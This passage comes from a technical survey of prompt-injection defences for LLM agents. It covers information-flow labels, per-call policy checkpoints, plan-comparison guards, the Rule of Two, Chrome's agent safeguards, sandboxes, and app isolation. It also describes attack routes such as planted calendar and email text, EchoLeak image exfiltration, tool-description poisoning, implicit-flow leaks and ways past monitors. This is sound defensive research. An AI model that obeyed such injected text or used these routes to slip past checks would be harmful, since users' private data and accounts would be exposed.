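Many agents already ask a person to approve consequential calls. An agent with labels can skip this step whenever a call complies with policy, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of utility overlook this benefit. Earlier studies compared a protected agent that could not ask for approval with an unprotected one that acted as though every call had been approved.

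They propose two measures. One is the total number of approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes. The other is the share of tasks it completes with at most $k$ approvals each. If $v_i$ is the number of calls in task $i$ that don't comply with policy, then for $n$ tasks

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k=\frac{\text{number of completed tasks with } v_i\le k}{n}.$$

TCR stands for task completion rate. With $k=0$, it counts only tasks that the agent finishes without any human help.

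Kolluri and colleagues then modified FIDES to make a planner called PRUDENTIA. FIDES's planner isn't given the policies, so it may open a variable even when this will block its next call. PRUDENTIA is given each tool's policy and the conversation's current label, and before opening a variable it must explain why it needs to.

It can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential call. If the planner reads the email without endorsement, the conversation becomes untrusted and the user must approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can make the calls without asking again.

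On AgentDojo without attacks, the results with OpenAI's o3-mini were:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

Most of the reduction in approvals here came from the labels and FIDES's hidden variables. PRUDENTIA made a bigger difference with o4-mini, needing 19.2 approvals to FIDES's 36.8. It also completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%), which can lower its count because only approvals in completed tasks are included. But a gap of two or three tasks probably explains little of a difference of nearly 18 approvals.

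PRUDENTIA needed no approvals on the WASP benchmark, and no attack succeeded. The user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, both of which the agent can do without reading what other people have written.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would need approval and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop the malicious ones. This assumption matters more for endorsement than for single approvals, because endorsing an email with a hidden instruction lets the agent follow that instruction with trusted status, while approving a bad call permits only one bad action. But someone who answers one question may read it more carefully than someone who answers ten, and the study can't show which effect is larger. The planner can't ask users to endorse a wider set of readers for private data, because Kolluri and colleagues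 thought that decision depended too much on the situation.

### What a branch can reveal

The labels so far follow values as a program copies and combines them. But information can also pass through the program's choices. Suppose a supplier has asked whether the user is free at three o'clock, and the program contains these two lines:

```
if is_free(entries, "3pm"):
    send_email(to=supplier, body="Yes")
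```

The planner wrote the word "Yes" before anyone read the calendar, so the word is trusted and anyone may read it. But the supplier learns something about a private calendar from whether the email arrives. An outsider can also block the email by planting a false appointment at three. The branch therefore reveals private data and depends on untrusted data, although neither reaches the email's arguments. Security researchers call this an *implicit flow*.

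The usual remedy is to add the condition's label to every call and new value inside the `if`. The supplier isn't allowed to read the calendar, so the interpreter blocks the email.

For private data, FIDES formally guarantees only *explicit secrecy*, which covers direct flows but not what an attacker can infer from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive, since it would essentially forbid the agent to call any tool with publicly visible effects after reading something private. Web browsers make a similar compromise.

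CaMeL does label the branch, and Garby and colleagues confirm that it blocks a program like the one above. They found a gap, however, when a program changes a variable inside one branch and uses it later. Their example, adapted to the calendar, looks like this:

```
busy = True
reply = True
if is_free(entries, "3pm"): busy = False
if busy: reply = False
if reply: send_email(to=supplier, body="Yes")
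```

If the user is free, the third line sets `busy` to false and gives it a private label. The program then skips the fourth line, so `reply` stays true and keeps its public label, which allows the last line to send the email. If the user isn't free, the fourth line makes `reply` false and no email goes out. The supplier learns the same thing as before, but CaMeL's interpreter doesn't detect the leak because it only updates labels on lines it runs. J. S. Fenton published the original version of this puzzle in 1974.

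Garby and colleagues also found that when a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer text, CaMeL can treat the result as trusted. This may be a more serious problem in practice than the five-line program, because programs routinely build text this way. An attacker can't write the five-line program, since the planner reads only the user's request, and a planner is unlikely to write it by accident. Such gaps mean that nobody can prove CaMeL's labels are always right.

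### A proof that covers the interpreter

Garby and colleagues proved this for the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language they designed. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language that theorists use to study programs, with commands to send a prompt to a model, copy a conversation temporarily, and clear it. Every value and every conversation has a label. A developer can build the dual LLM pattern from these parts by having a model read untrusted text in a cleared copy of the conversation.

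The main theorem is a form of *noninterference*, which concerns an observer who may see only values with certain labels, such as the trusted ones. If two sets of inputs differ only in data the observer may not see, the observer should get the same results from both. Language models respond randomly, so the theorem compares probabilities of results. It also makes an allowance for programs that don't finish, because an observer can learn something from whether a program stops.

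Let $\mu(q)$ and $\nu(q)$ be the probabilities of seeing result $q$ with the first and second set of inputs, and let $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ be the probabilities that the program doesn't finish. Then

$$\frac12\sum_q|\mu(q)-\nu(q)|\le\frac{d_\mu+d_\nu}{2}.$$

If the program always finishes, the right side is zero and untrusted data can't affect trusted results. If it fails to finish 4% of the time with one set of inputs and 10% with the other, the left side can be at most 0.07.

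To achieve this, the interpreter stops a program that tries to change public information inside a branch with a private condition. Garby and colleagues wrote the interpreter and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, so the theorem applies to the software that calls the model, including when it runs code the model has written. The theorem assumes that the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and put a check on each sensitive tool. The calculus also treats all data sources as part of the program, and they accept that a better account would include outside services.

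Strict labels would make many tasks impossible, so a program may endorse untrusted data with an explicit command. A second theorem guarantees that endorsement can't expose private data, whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses. But the attacker can still influence trusted results, because endorsement is meant to let untrusted data affect them.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in this language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori tests its program on made-up data until the program works, then runs it once on the real account. This avoids an ordinary retry loop, in which every new plan would be untrusted once the first attempt had read untrusted data.

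With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of tasks when there was no attack and 65% when there was one. Across three models, fixed attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Much of this low success rate is due to the architecture, because in about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the program would never contain the call the attacker needs.

Both successful attacks replaced the contents of a file that the user had asked the agent to read and use to make a payment. The planner had endorsed the file's contents, so the interpreter allowed the payment. When the researchers removed endorsement, no such attack succeeded with either of the two models they tested, but utility without attacks fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with one and from 64.6% to 54.2% with the other. These figures have wide margins of error because there were only 16 tasks. Randori also gets some of its advantage over CaMeL by letting the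 planner grant exceptions that CaMeL would refer to the user. The planner grants them before it reads any untrusted data, but the theorems don't prevent it from granting too many.

### Which leaks an injection adds

Dongol takes a different approach that requires no list of permitted readers. As the previous section explained, an agent is secure in this sense if an injection lets the attacker learn nothing that they couldn't have learned from a reference agent that never obeys untrusted text. Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove or refute this for 25 small example agents. Several of them differ only in when the agent loses a tool or in what the user approves:

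| Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Reads an email and can still fetch web pages | Leaks |
| Loses the fetch tool when it reads the email | Secure |
| Reads an email, then a secret, then gives up the send tool | Leaks |
| Reads an email, gives up the send tool, then reads a secret | Can leak what was already in memory |
| Gives up the send tool before it reads the email | Secure |
| User approves the next message, whatever it contains | Leaks |
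| User approves the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can see when each step happens |

A general theorem covers the "secure" cases in which an agent loses a tool. If an agent's first read of untrusted data permanently removes every tool that an injection could call, then every plan is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages the agent sends. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The protection also limits what the agent can do, since an agent that loses its send tool when it reads an email can't reply to that email.

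The last row of the table involves an implicit flow. Suppose the user approves one exact reply, and an injection tries to send a private value instead. The software blocks the injected message unless the private value equals the approved reply. In that case the reply goes out one step early, and an attacker who can measure the timing learns the private value.

Dongol's examples also include dual LLM agents and checks on CaMeL-like tags. Without tags, an attacker who controls the quarantined model's answer can make it repeat a private value, which the agent then leaks when it makes a planned call to send the answer. A check on which calls the agent makes would not detect this leak. If the answer carries a tag from the private value, ordinary software can refuse to send it to anyone who isn't a permitted reader.

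Dongol's framework can classify an agent as secure even when it leaks an entire secret. In one example, the reference agent receives a guess from the attacker and replies whether it matches a secret. An injection then makes the real agent send the whole secret. This counts as secure because, for any two possible secrets, there is some guess to which the reference agent would reply differently. Dongol defines a stricter version to deal with such cases. The framework also covers only leaks, so it does not address an injection that pays the wrong account without revealing anything.

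### Labels that outlast the conversation

An agent with long-term memory can read a malicious value one day and use it on another. In SPA's main example, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains the attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. If the agent stored the account number without its label, the number now looks like the agent's own knowledge.

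SPA stores each result with its label and a description of what it represents. On Tuesday, the planner sees the description, which is enough to identify the right invoice. It then writes a complete plan, without seeing the account number or any other text from the invoice, in a small language with only six kinds of step. Before any tool runs, ordinary software works out the labels for the whole plan, including labels passed through branches, and rejects the plan if any step would break a policy. When an accepted plan runs, any stored value it retrieves still has its original label.

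The planner gets only one attempt per request and no feedback on why the software rejects a plan, so an attacker can't use repeated rejections to steer it towards a plan the software will accept. The planner also can't try again when a user's legitimate request fails.

AgentDojo clears an agent's memory after each task, so the researchers created AgentDojo-MQ, in which later requests depend on earlier results. With label checks on, fixed attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time on AgentDojo and 0.2% on AgentDojo-MQ. When a later request needed a stored result, the agent retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the checks and 95.4% without them.

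The checks reduced utility by much more, from 53.0% to 29.0% on AgentDojo without attacks and from 62.5% to 35.3% on AgentDojo-MQ. This was mainly because SPA rejected plans that used outside data in actions requiring trusted data. A genuine invoice from Acme arrives by the same route as a forged one and gets the same label, so a policy that requires a trusted account number blocks both payments.

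## Checking and limiting each tool call

To enforce labels, software must compare them with a policy just before a tool call takes effect. The same checkpoint can work without labels by comparing each proposed call with a list of what the current task allows. Developers can add this label-free version to an ordinary agent without changing its loop or context, but they then have no record of where a value came from.

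### The checkpoint and its three conditions

The checkpoint receives the tool's name and arguments from the model and applies the policy. It then runs the call, blocks it or prompts the user to decide. When it blocks a call, it usually returns an error message so that the agent can try something else.

Ordinary access control isn't enough here, because an agent typically uses the user's own login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. In the schedule task, the mail server will accept any email the agent sends, because the user could have sent it too.

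In computer security, a component that checks every access is called a *reference monitor*. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force set three conditions for one: programs must always go through it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to verify completely.

Agents make all three conditions harder to meet. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways to install its checkpoint. It can run as a proxy between the agent and its outside tools, which requires no change to the agent but misses calls to built-in tools. It can also run as a library inside the agent, which covers those calls too but requires the developer to edit some code.

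If a model revises the policy during a task, an attacker may also be able to change what the policy allows by misleading the model with text, without breaking into any system.

A program that compares an email address with a list can be a few lines long, which makes it small enough to verify. Nobody can verify a language model in the same way, so a checkpoint that uses a model to decide fails the third condition, even if it does well in tests.

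### Rules for the schedule task

A simplified policy for sending today's schedule to John Doe needs two rules:

```
allow read_calendar when date == today
allow send_email when to == "john.doe@company.com"
```

The checkpoint blocks any call that matches neither rule. Suppose the planted calendar entry takes over the model completely, so that the agent attempts whatever the attacker wants:

| Proposed call | Result |
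|---|---|
| Search the inbox | Blocked |
| Email the schedule to an outsider | Blocked |
| Email the schedule to John Doe with a planted link | Allowed |
| Email John Doe ten times | Allowed |

The last row shows how the rules differ from a fixed plan. They limit which calls the agent can make, but not their order or number, so they don't provide control-flow integrity in the strict sense. In exchange, the agent is more flexible and can, for example, retry a call if the calendar service fails.

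The rules also depend on the address being in the user's request. If John's new address is only in his latest email, whoever writes the policy beforehand can't include it. They can allow any address, allow only addresses at the company, or have the checkpoint prompt the user.

### Rules written by people

Someone who knows a tool well can write a precise rule for it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* includes one for posting to a channel in Teams, the company's chat software. If the agent has read only trusted data, the system sends the message. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and checks whether they may all read the message. If some may not, it asks the user and shows who would gain access.

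Somebody has to write and maintain such a rule for every tool, and a fixed set of rules rarely suits every task. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tried two fixed sets on an assistant that manages files and email, using 20 tasks such as removing duplicate files and emailing the user a list of them. The assistant completed none under rules that forbade all changes, because every task involves writing something. It completed an average of 12.2 over five trials under rules that allowed everything except deletion, but those rules didn't stop it from forwarding emails when it shouldn't.

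### Rules written for each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has a model write new rules for each request. The model receives the request, the tool documentation and any other information the developer trusts. In their prototype, that information included email addresses and the names of files and folders. For each tool, the model decides whether the task needs it and writes a pattern that the arguments must match. It also gives a short reason, which a person can check. Ordinary code then checks every call against the patterns.

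In one example, the user Alice asks the agent to answer urgent emails about work. The model's rules allow the agent to send an email if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com and the subject contains "urgent". They forbid the agent from deleting any email.

The recipient rule has a mistake that a reviewer could easily miss. Its pattern only checks for "@work.com" somewhere in the address, so it would also accept an address at work.com.example.org, which could belong to anyone. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a later version use a simpler rule language, because such patterns are hard to get right.

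With Conseca, the assistant completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks on average, compared with 14.0 without a policy. Conseca's rules sometimes forbade harmless steps that a task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the agent couldn't find another way to finish.

To test security, the researchers planted an email with a request to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. The test used only one planted email, so it can't show how often the method fails.

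An attacker can influence Conseca's rules only if the developer trusts the wrong information. That could happen fairly easily, since the sender of an attachment chooses its file name. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that even an email address could contain an instruction, and that the model can't predict what to allow when a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

### Rules that change during the task

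Progent is designed to handle requests like this. In Shi and colleagues' main example, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. A model then proposes new rules that let the agent read emails, look up the account name and post to Slack. Once the agent has found the name, the model restricts posts to that account.

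Each change is either a *narrowing* or an *expansion*. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P),$$

and otherwise it is an expansion. A change that removes ten permissions and adds one is therefore an expansion. Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove whether one logical condition implies another, to decide which kind each change is. It applies a narrowing immediately, but an expansion needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

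In the example, one of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. This may lead the model that writes the rules to propose one that allows the forwarding. The solver classifies the proposal as an expansion, so the rule has no effect unless someone approves it.

To update the rules, the model has to read the tool result, including any text from an attacker. A separate call to the model first decides, without seeing the result, whether an update is needed, but this only reduces how often the attacker's text reaches the model that writes the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile results may loosen the rules. The solver blocks any expansion of permissions that hasn't been approved, but it can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate. Alice's request and the attacker's both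 arrive in emails and require new permissions, so whoever approves expansions has to tell them apart.

Automatic narrowing also carries a risk. Before the agent looks up the account name, the rules allow it to post to Slack accounts other than the user's. If an attacker could falsify the lookup result, the model might restrict posts to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept this as a narrowing.

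Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules:

| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a careful person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

They report that utility stayed about the same, with and without attacks. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before reading any untrusted data.

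The main result, 1.0%, comes from a setting meant to represent a careless user who approves everything. Monotonic confinement offers no protection there, because the user never refuses an expansion. The figure therefore mostly reflects how rarely these attacks got GPT-4o to write a bad rule. The 0% result instead assumes a reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone or accept an attacker's address.

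In these tests, only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a person wouldn't have many to review. Refusing all expansions gave the lowest attack success rate of the automatic settings. But an agent that can't expand its permissions couldn't complete Alice's request after finding the email.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could recognise these tools without knowing beforehand which ones to trust. Handwritten rules that used this knowledge reduced attack success to 0%.

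The developers also tried three adaptive attacks on the rule writer, including an instruction to allow all tools, and reported only marginal increases in attack success. All of these results are the developers' own. A later section compares them with independent tests.

Shi and colleagues excluded two of AgentDojo's attacker goals from their results. In both, the attacker wants the agent to prefer a different hotel. Their reason was that an attacker who controls the hotel's listing can change it without any injection. That may be true, but excluding these goals also means the test didn't cover attacks that use only permitted calls, which Progent isn't designed to stop.

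Other systems have models make security decisions after reading untrusted text. AgentArmor, for example, enforces fixed rules about data flow but relies on a model to work out where the data flowed. Xiang and colleagues object that this model reads raw tool results, so an attacker who fools it can get a forbidden call past a correct rule. Their criticism of Progent's updates may concern a version without the solver.

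### Comparing calls with a reference plan

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, avoid updates altogether. Their system runs an ordinary agent alongside a separate planner that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. The planner lists the calls it expects the task to need. When the agent proposes a call, software compares it with the list:

- If the tool and all its arguments match an entry exactly, the call goes ahead.
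- If the tool isn't on the list, the software blocks the call.
- If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, a second model decides whether the difference is harmless.

The second model is there because two models rarely write every argument the same way. For instance, the planner might write "last_week" where the agent writes "lastweek".

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard with DeepSeek-V3.2 on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection cases. They instructed the agent to execute any command it found in a tool result, so that the model's own caution wouldn't hide weaknesses in the defence:

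| | Direct harm, such as a money transfer | Data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success with no defence | 56.90% | 88.67% |
| Attack success with PlanGuard | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms if every mismatch is blocked | 27.00% | 38.01% |
| False alarms with the second model | 0.97% | 3.28% |

The success rate across both kinds of attack fell from 72.8% to 0%, and the overall false alarm rate was 1.49%. Without the second model, the software would block about a third of legitimate actions.

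InjecAgent has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so a typical attack probably requires a tool that isn't on the planner's list. The software blocks such calls without using a model. The 0% is therefore much weaker evidence about attacks that use a listed tool with the wrong arguments, such as a payment to the wrong account, where blocking the call depends on the second model.

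Gong and Deng argue that an attacker couldn't easily fool the second model, because tools reject unexpected text in fields such as dates and amounts. They didn't test this with adaptive attacks, and the argument doesn't cover the body of an email, which can contain any text. The second model also reads the agent's explanation for the call, which the agent wrote after reading the attacker's text.

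Like other designs that plan first, PlanGuard may lack some values when it plans. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the planner can predict a payment but not the account number. The planner's list of expected calls also doesn't record how often the agent may make each call, so an injection might get the agent to pay a legitimate bill twice.

A newer system, *APEX* (2026), handles values that aren't known in advance. Before the agent reads untrusted data, a model turns the user's request into a contract that records where each argument may come from. In the invoice example, the contract could allow one payment to the account number on Acme's invoice, even though nobody has read the number yet. When the agent proposes a payment, the software traces the account number back to the recorded tool results and blocks the payment if it can't derive the number in the permitted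 way.

APEX also plants decoys by replacing some untrusted values that the task doesn't need, such as an address in an email, with random text. If the random text later appears in a proposed call, the agent must have used information that the contract didn't permit, and the software stops the call.

The developers report an attack success rate of 0% on five benchmarks, 0.56% on a sixth, and 0% against their adaptive attacks. The formal argument for the contract check assumes that the contract is correct and that a model chooses correctly whenever several values satisfy it. Attacks within the contract's terms, such as false information in an email thread that the user asked the agent to answer, are out of scope.

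### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

All these policies require a person or a model to work out what each task needs. A coarser approach is to limit which abilities an agent can have at the same time, whatever the task.

McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes the combination that Willison named, in which an agent has access to private data, processes untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send them the private data. If the agent lacks any one of the three, the attacker can't steal data this way.

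EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, involved all three. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email with planted text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve this email along with internal files and treat the planted text as an instruction. Copilot's answer would then include an image whose web address contained private data. The employee's software would send that data outside the company when it loaded the image, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

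The agent didn't need a tool for sending messages, so a checkpoint that covers only tool calls would have missed this leak. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on the agent's text output from Progent's scope. Microsoft suggests treating links to sites not on an approved list as public channels, so that displaying a link is subject to the same policies as posting a message.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

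- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's example email assistant and the agent in the schedule task both have all three. A developer could comply by having the agent draft the email and letting the user send it. The developer could also prevent the agent from seeing invitations sent by outsiders, but then the schedule may be incomplete.

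An attacker can do harm through an agent that reads untrusted input and can change something, even without seeing any private data. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that reads public bug reports and can correct files. Text in a report could make the agent overwrite the settings that control how the software is built. Meta therefore goes too far in labeling every combination of two properties "Safe" in a diagram described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025).

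Build settings could be classed as a sensitive system, which would give this agent all three properties. By that standard, though, nearly anything worth changing might count as sensitive, and the rule would allow few useful agents that can both read untrusted text and act.

An agent can also cause harm without reading anything from an attacker. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Alex has received a preview of the quarterly sales figures from Priya and an email from Marco, a curious colleague who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. The agent might reveal them in its reply to Marco. The Rule of Two doesn't cover this case because it concerns prompt injection, not ordinary mistakes.

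The words "within a session" matter for agents with long-term memory because, as in the Acme invoice example, splitting a task into two sessions helps only if nothing untrusted passes between them.

With data labels, software can apply the same limit based on what an agent has actually read, instead of permanently removing a tool. Microsoft gives the example of a coding assistant that can see a company's private code on GitHub, a site where developers share software. In a public project, a stranger posts a request for private information to be added as a comment. Once the assistant has read both the post and the private code, the policy stops it from posting publicly. The assistant can still work without interruption on tasks that involve only public or only private projects.

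### Google's browser agent

Google's Chrome browser has an agent that can visit websites, click and type for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google tries to limit what an injection can do. The model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages directly, so an attacker can still influence it. For protection, Chrome relies on separate checks of the actions the model proposes.

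A second model, the *User Alignment Critic*, examines each proposed action and rejects any that don't serve the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. After a rejection, the planner receives feedback and tries again. If it keeps failing, it can return control to the user. Parker says that the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design.

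With so little information, the critic can probably detect that a bank transfer is unrelated to buying a T-shirt, but it is less likely to detect that a false review led the agent to choose a counterfeit T-shirt.

Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. It keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The model doesn't see advertisements on a page if they come from a site on neither list. A *gating function* that reads no untrusted web content decides which sites to add. Chrome also checks web addresses the model writes itself and allows only known public ones, because a made-up address could contain private data.

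This design could stop an injection on a recipe site from making the agent open the user's email. But the first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent may act. Parker explains that Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before adjusting them.

The agent must also ask the user's permission before opening any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before signing in with a saved password, which the model never sees. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, it "will try to pause", in Parker's words. This is a weaker promise, presumably because a model has to recognise which clicks will have these effects.

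In *Future Mode Part 2*, published eight months later, Berschadski (2026) describes the same critic, site limits and stops for approval as part of Chrome's offering for businesses. He writes that the critic instantly vetoes an action if someone tries to take over the agent through an injection. Neither he nor Parker gives an attack success rate, so it's hard to know how often the veto works. Google runs automated attacks against the agent and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

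### Sandboxes and approval prompts

Coding agents need a different kind of limit because they often have a tool that runs commands on the user's computer, and one command can do almost anything the user can. Allowing or forbidding the whole tool is too crude, but it's difficult to write a pattern that separates dangerous commands from harmless ones.

Products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can run commands in a *sandbox*, where the operating system restricts which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. These limits also apply to any program the command starts, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate what every command will do.

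A sandbox can't determine whether a permitted action is wise. Xiang and colleagues consider a coding agent that finds advice to install a software package that looks relevant to the task but is malicious. People also follow bad advice of this kind. If the task requires installing packages, the sandbox has to allow some installations.

When neither rules nor a sandbox can settle a case, most systems ask the user. Xiang and colleagues argue that some questions can only be answered this way. For instance, even a perfect model would have to ask which emails the user considers urgent.

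But Microsoft shares Willison's worry that frequent approval requests make people less careful. A request also helps only if it shows the user the risk. A user who sees only that the agent is about to send an email will probably approve, since they asked for one. In the wrong-address example, they would need to see that the address came from a message an outsider may have written.

### Adoption in mainstream frameworks

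In May 2026, Microsoft added a version of FIDES to its Agent Framework, giving a mainstream framework for building agents both data labels and a planner that software can isolate from untrusted text. The feature is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. According to Microsoft's documentation, it is available only for Python, with a version for Microsoft's .NET platform to follow.

Once a developer turns it on, it hides untrusted tool results behind variable names by default, as the research version does. Developers can instead let the main model read everything and rely only on the labels to block calls.

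The second setting can block useful actions. The bug-report agent has a tool for changing files so that it can fix obvious typing errors. Under this setting, reading a stranger's report makes the whole context untrusted, and the software then refuses to change any file unless the user approves. The agent therefore can't fix even a genuine error by itself after reading about it.

Microsoft's May announcement and its documentation give different defaults for tools that a developer forgets to label. The announcement describes such a tool's results as trusted and public, while the documentation describes them as untrusted and public. The documented default is safer against injection, because policies will then block consequential calls. Neither default protects private data, since the software would treat the contents of an unlabelled private file as something anyone may read.

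Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental labels to Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. The CLI enforces policies for some GitHub tools, but not yet for the rest or for other providers' tools. If the developer asks, GitHub's tool server labels the data it returns, marking content from public projects as untrusted and content from private projects as trusted.

Chrome's agent uses some of the same ideas but doesn't isolate its planner, which still reads raw web pages. Shi and colleagues wrote add-ons that connect Progent to two other popular frameworks, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK. With the add-ons, attack success fell to around 1% in their tests. This suggests a checkpoint is fairly easy to add to existing agents, though it doesn't show that the frameworks' makers have adopted one.

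## Isolating tools, apps and agents from one another

A checkpoint that allows or blocks tool calls usually relies on each tool doing what its name suggests. But many agents load third-party tools, and some of these are malicious, like the lookalikes that got past Progent. A malicious tool can also influence an agent that never calls it.

### How a tool can change the plan before it runs

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues) divides a third-party app into a natural-language description, a schema that defines its inputs and outputs, and a function that carries out the task. The function runs only when the agent calls the app, but the description and schema enter the context before the model plans.

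Suppose the user in the schedule task has also installed a weather tool from a stranger. The task doesn't need this tool, but the model still reads its description alongside those of the calendar and email tools. If the weather tool's description includes a sentence about where emails should go, the model may mistake it for the developer's documentation of the email tool. The agent could then send the schedule to the wrong person without calling the weather tool.

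Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help here, but a handwritten rule that allows emails only to John Doe would still block the call. If a model writes the rule, as in Conseca, that model also reads the tool documentation, so the same sentence could affect the rule.

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives developers a standard way to connect tools to agents. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) explains how ChatGPT uses it. An app's developer runs a networked service called an MCP server, which offers tools and data. When the model chooses one of the tools, ChatGPT sends a structured call to the server and adds the reply to the conversation. The protocol fixes the format of these messages, but a correctly formatted tool description can still be deceptive. The developer can also change the server's content after a user has connected to it.

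In 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack it called *tool poisoning*, in which the description of a harmless-looking tool contained instructions that the model could read but the user would not normally see. An agent that mistook these instructions for legitimate documentation could then misuse other tools that the user trusted.

A year later, attackers could still manipulate a model through tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues planted text in several parts of an app's data and tested each part with OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Thinking. The model resisted all the text that arrived as structured data in a tool result, but text in a tool's description changed its behaviour. The test covered only one model on one platform, but it suggests that training a model to distrust tool results may not make it distrust tool descriptions.

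Some agents also load *skills*, which Pirch and colleagues describe as written guidance on how to reach a goal with a series of tool calls. A skill can include its own programs. Marketplaces for OpenClaw and similar agents offer more than a million skills, and in February 2026 the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. Skills are hard to review by reading them, because the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context.

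### IsolateGPT

Browsers and phones have long run each untrusted app in a separate process, with trusted software in between. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. It has a central *hub* and gives each app its own environment, called a *spoke*, with a separate model and memory.

Suppose the user asks the agent to email John Doe a report from a cloud drive. The system goes through these steps:

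1. The hub's planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available apps. It chooses the email app to lead the task and the drive app to assist.
2. The hub starts a spoke for the email app and, with the user's permission, passes it the request and the data it needs.
3. The email spoke asks the hub for a way to fetch a file. The hub replies with the format for such a request and for the answer.
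4. The email spoke sends its request to the hub, which passes it to the drive app's spoke. The file comes back by the same route.

The software that carries messages between the hub and the spokes contains no model, so an attacker can't manipulate it with written instructions. It drops any message with the wrong format. Software can also check simple values such as dates and whole numbers, but it can't determine whether free text is malicious. IsolateGPT therefore asks the user to screen free-text messages, with a warning if a request wasn't part of the hub's original plan. Users can save their choices to avoid repeated questions.

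Wu and colleagues aim to stop an attack on one app from spreading, for instance from a malicious email to private files on the drive. They don't try to stop the email from taking over the email app's own model. Separate spokes also prevent some accidents. If an app for novelists tells its model to be imaginative, the instruction shouldn't affect another app that diagnoses symptoms.

Wu and colleagues found that IsolateGPT protected against hostile apps and accidental interference in their own case studies and on attacks from an existing benchmark. On a set of LangChain tool-use tasks, it did as well as a version without isolation. The overhead was below 30% for 75.73% of the queries.

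### Three attacks through the hub

The hub's warnings depend on honest app descriptions, and Wu and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted them. Li and colleagues dropped this assumption and also examined what happens to the apps' answers. They attacked the public version of IsolateGPT with two invented ride-hailing apps, an honest one called MetroHail and a malicious one called QuickRide. The user wants to know the fare for a trip:

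| Where QuickRide puts its text | What the model confuses | Result |
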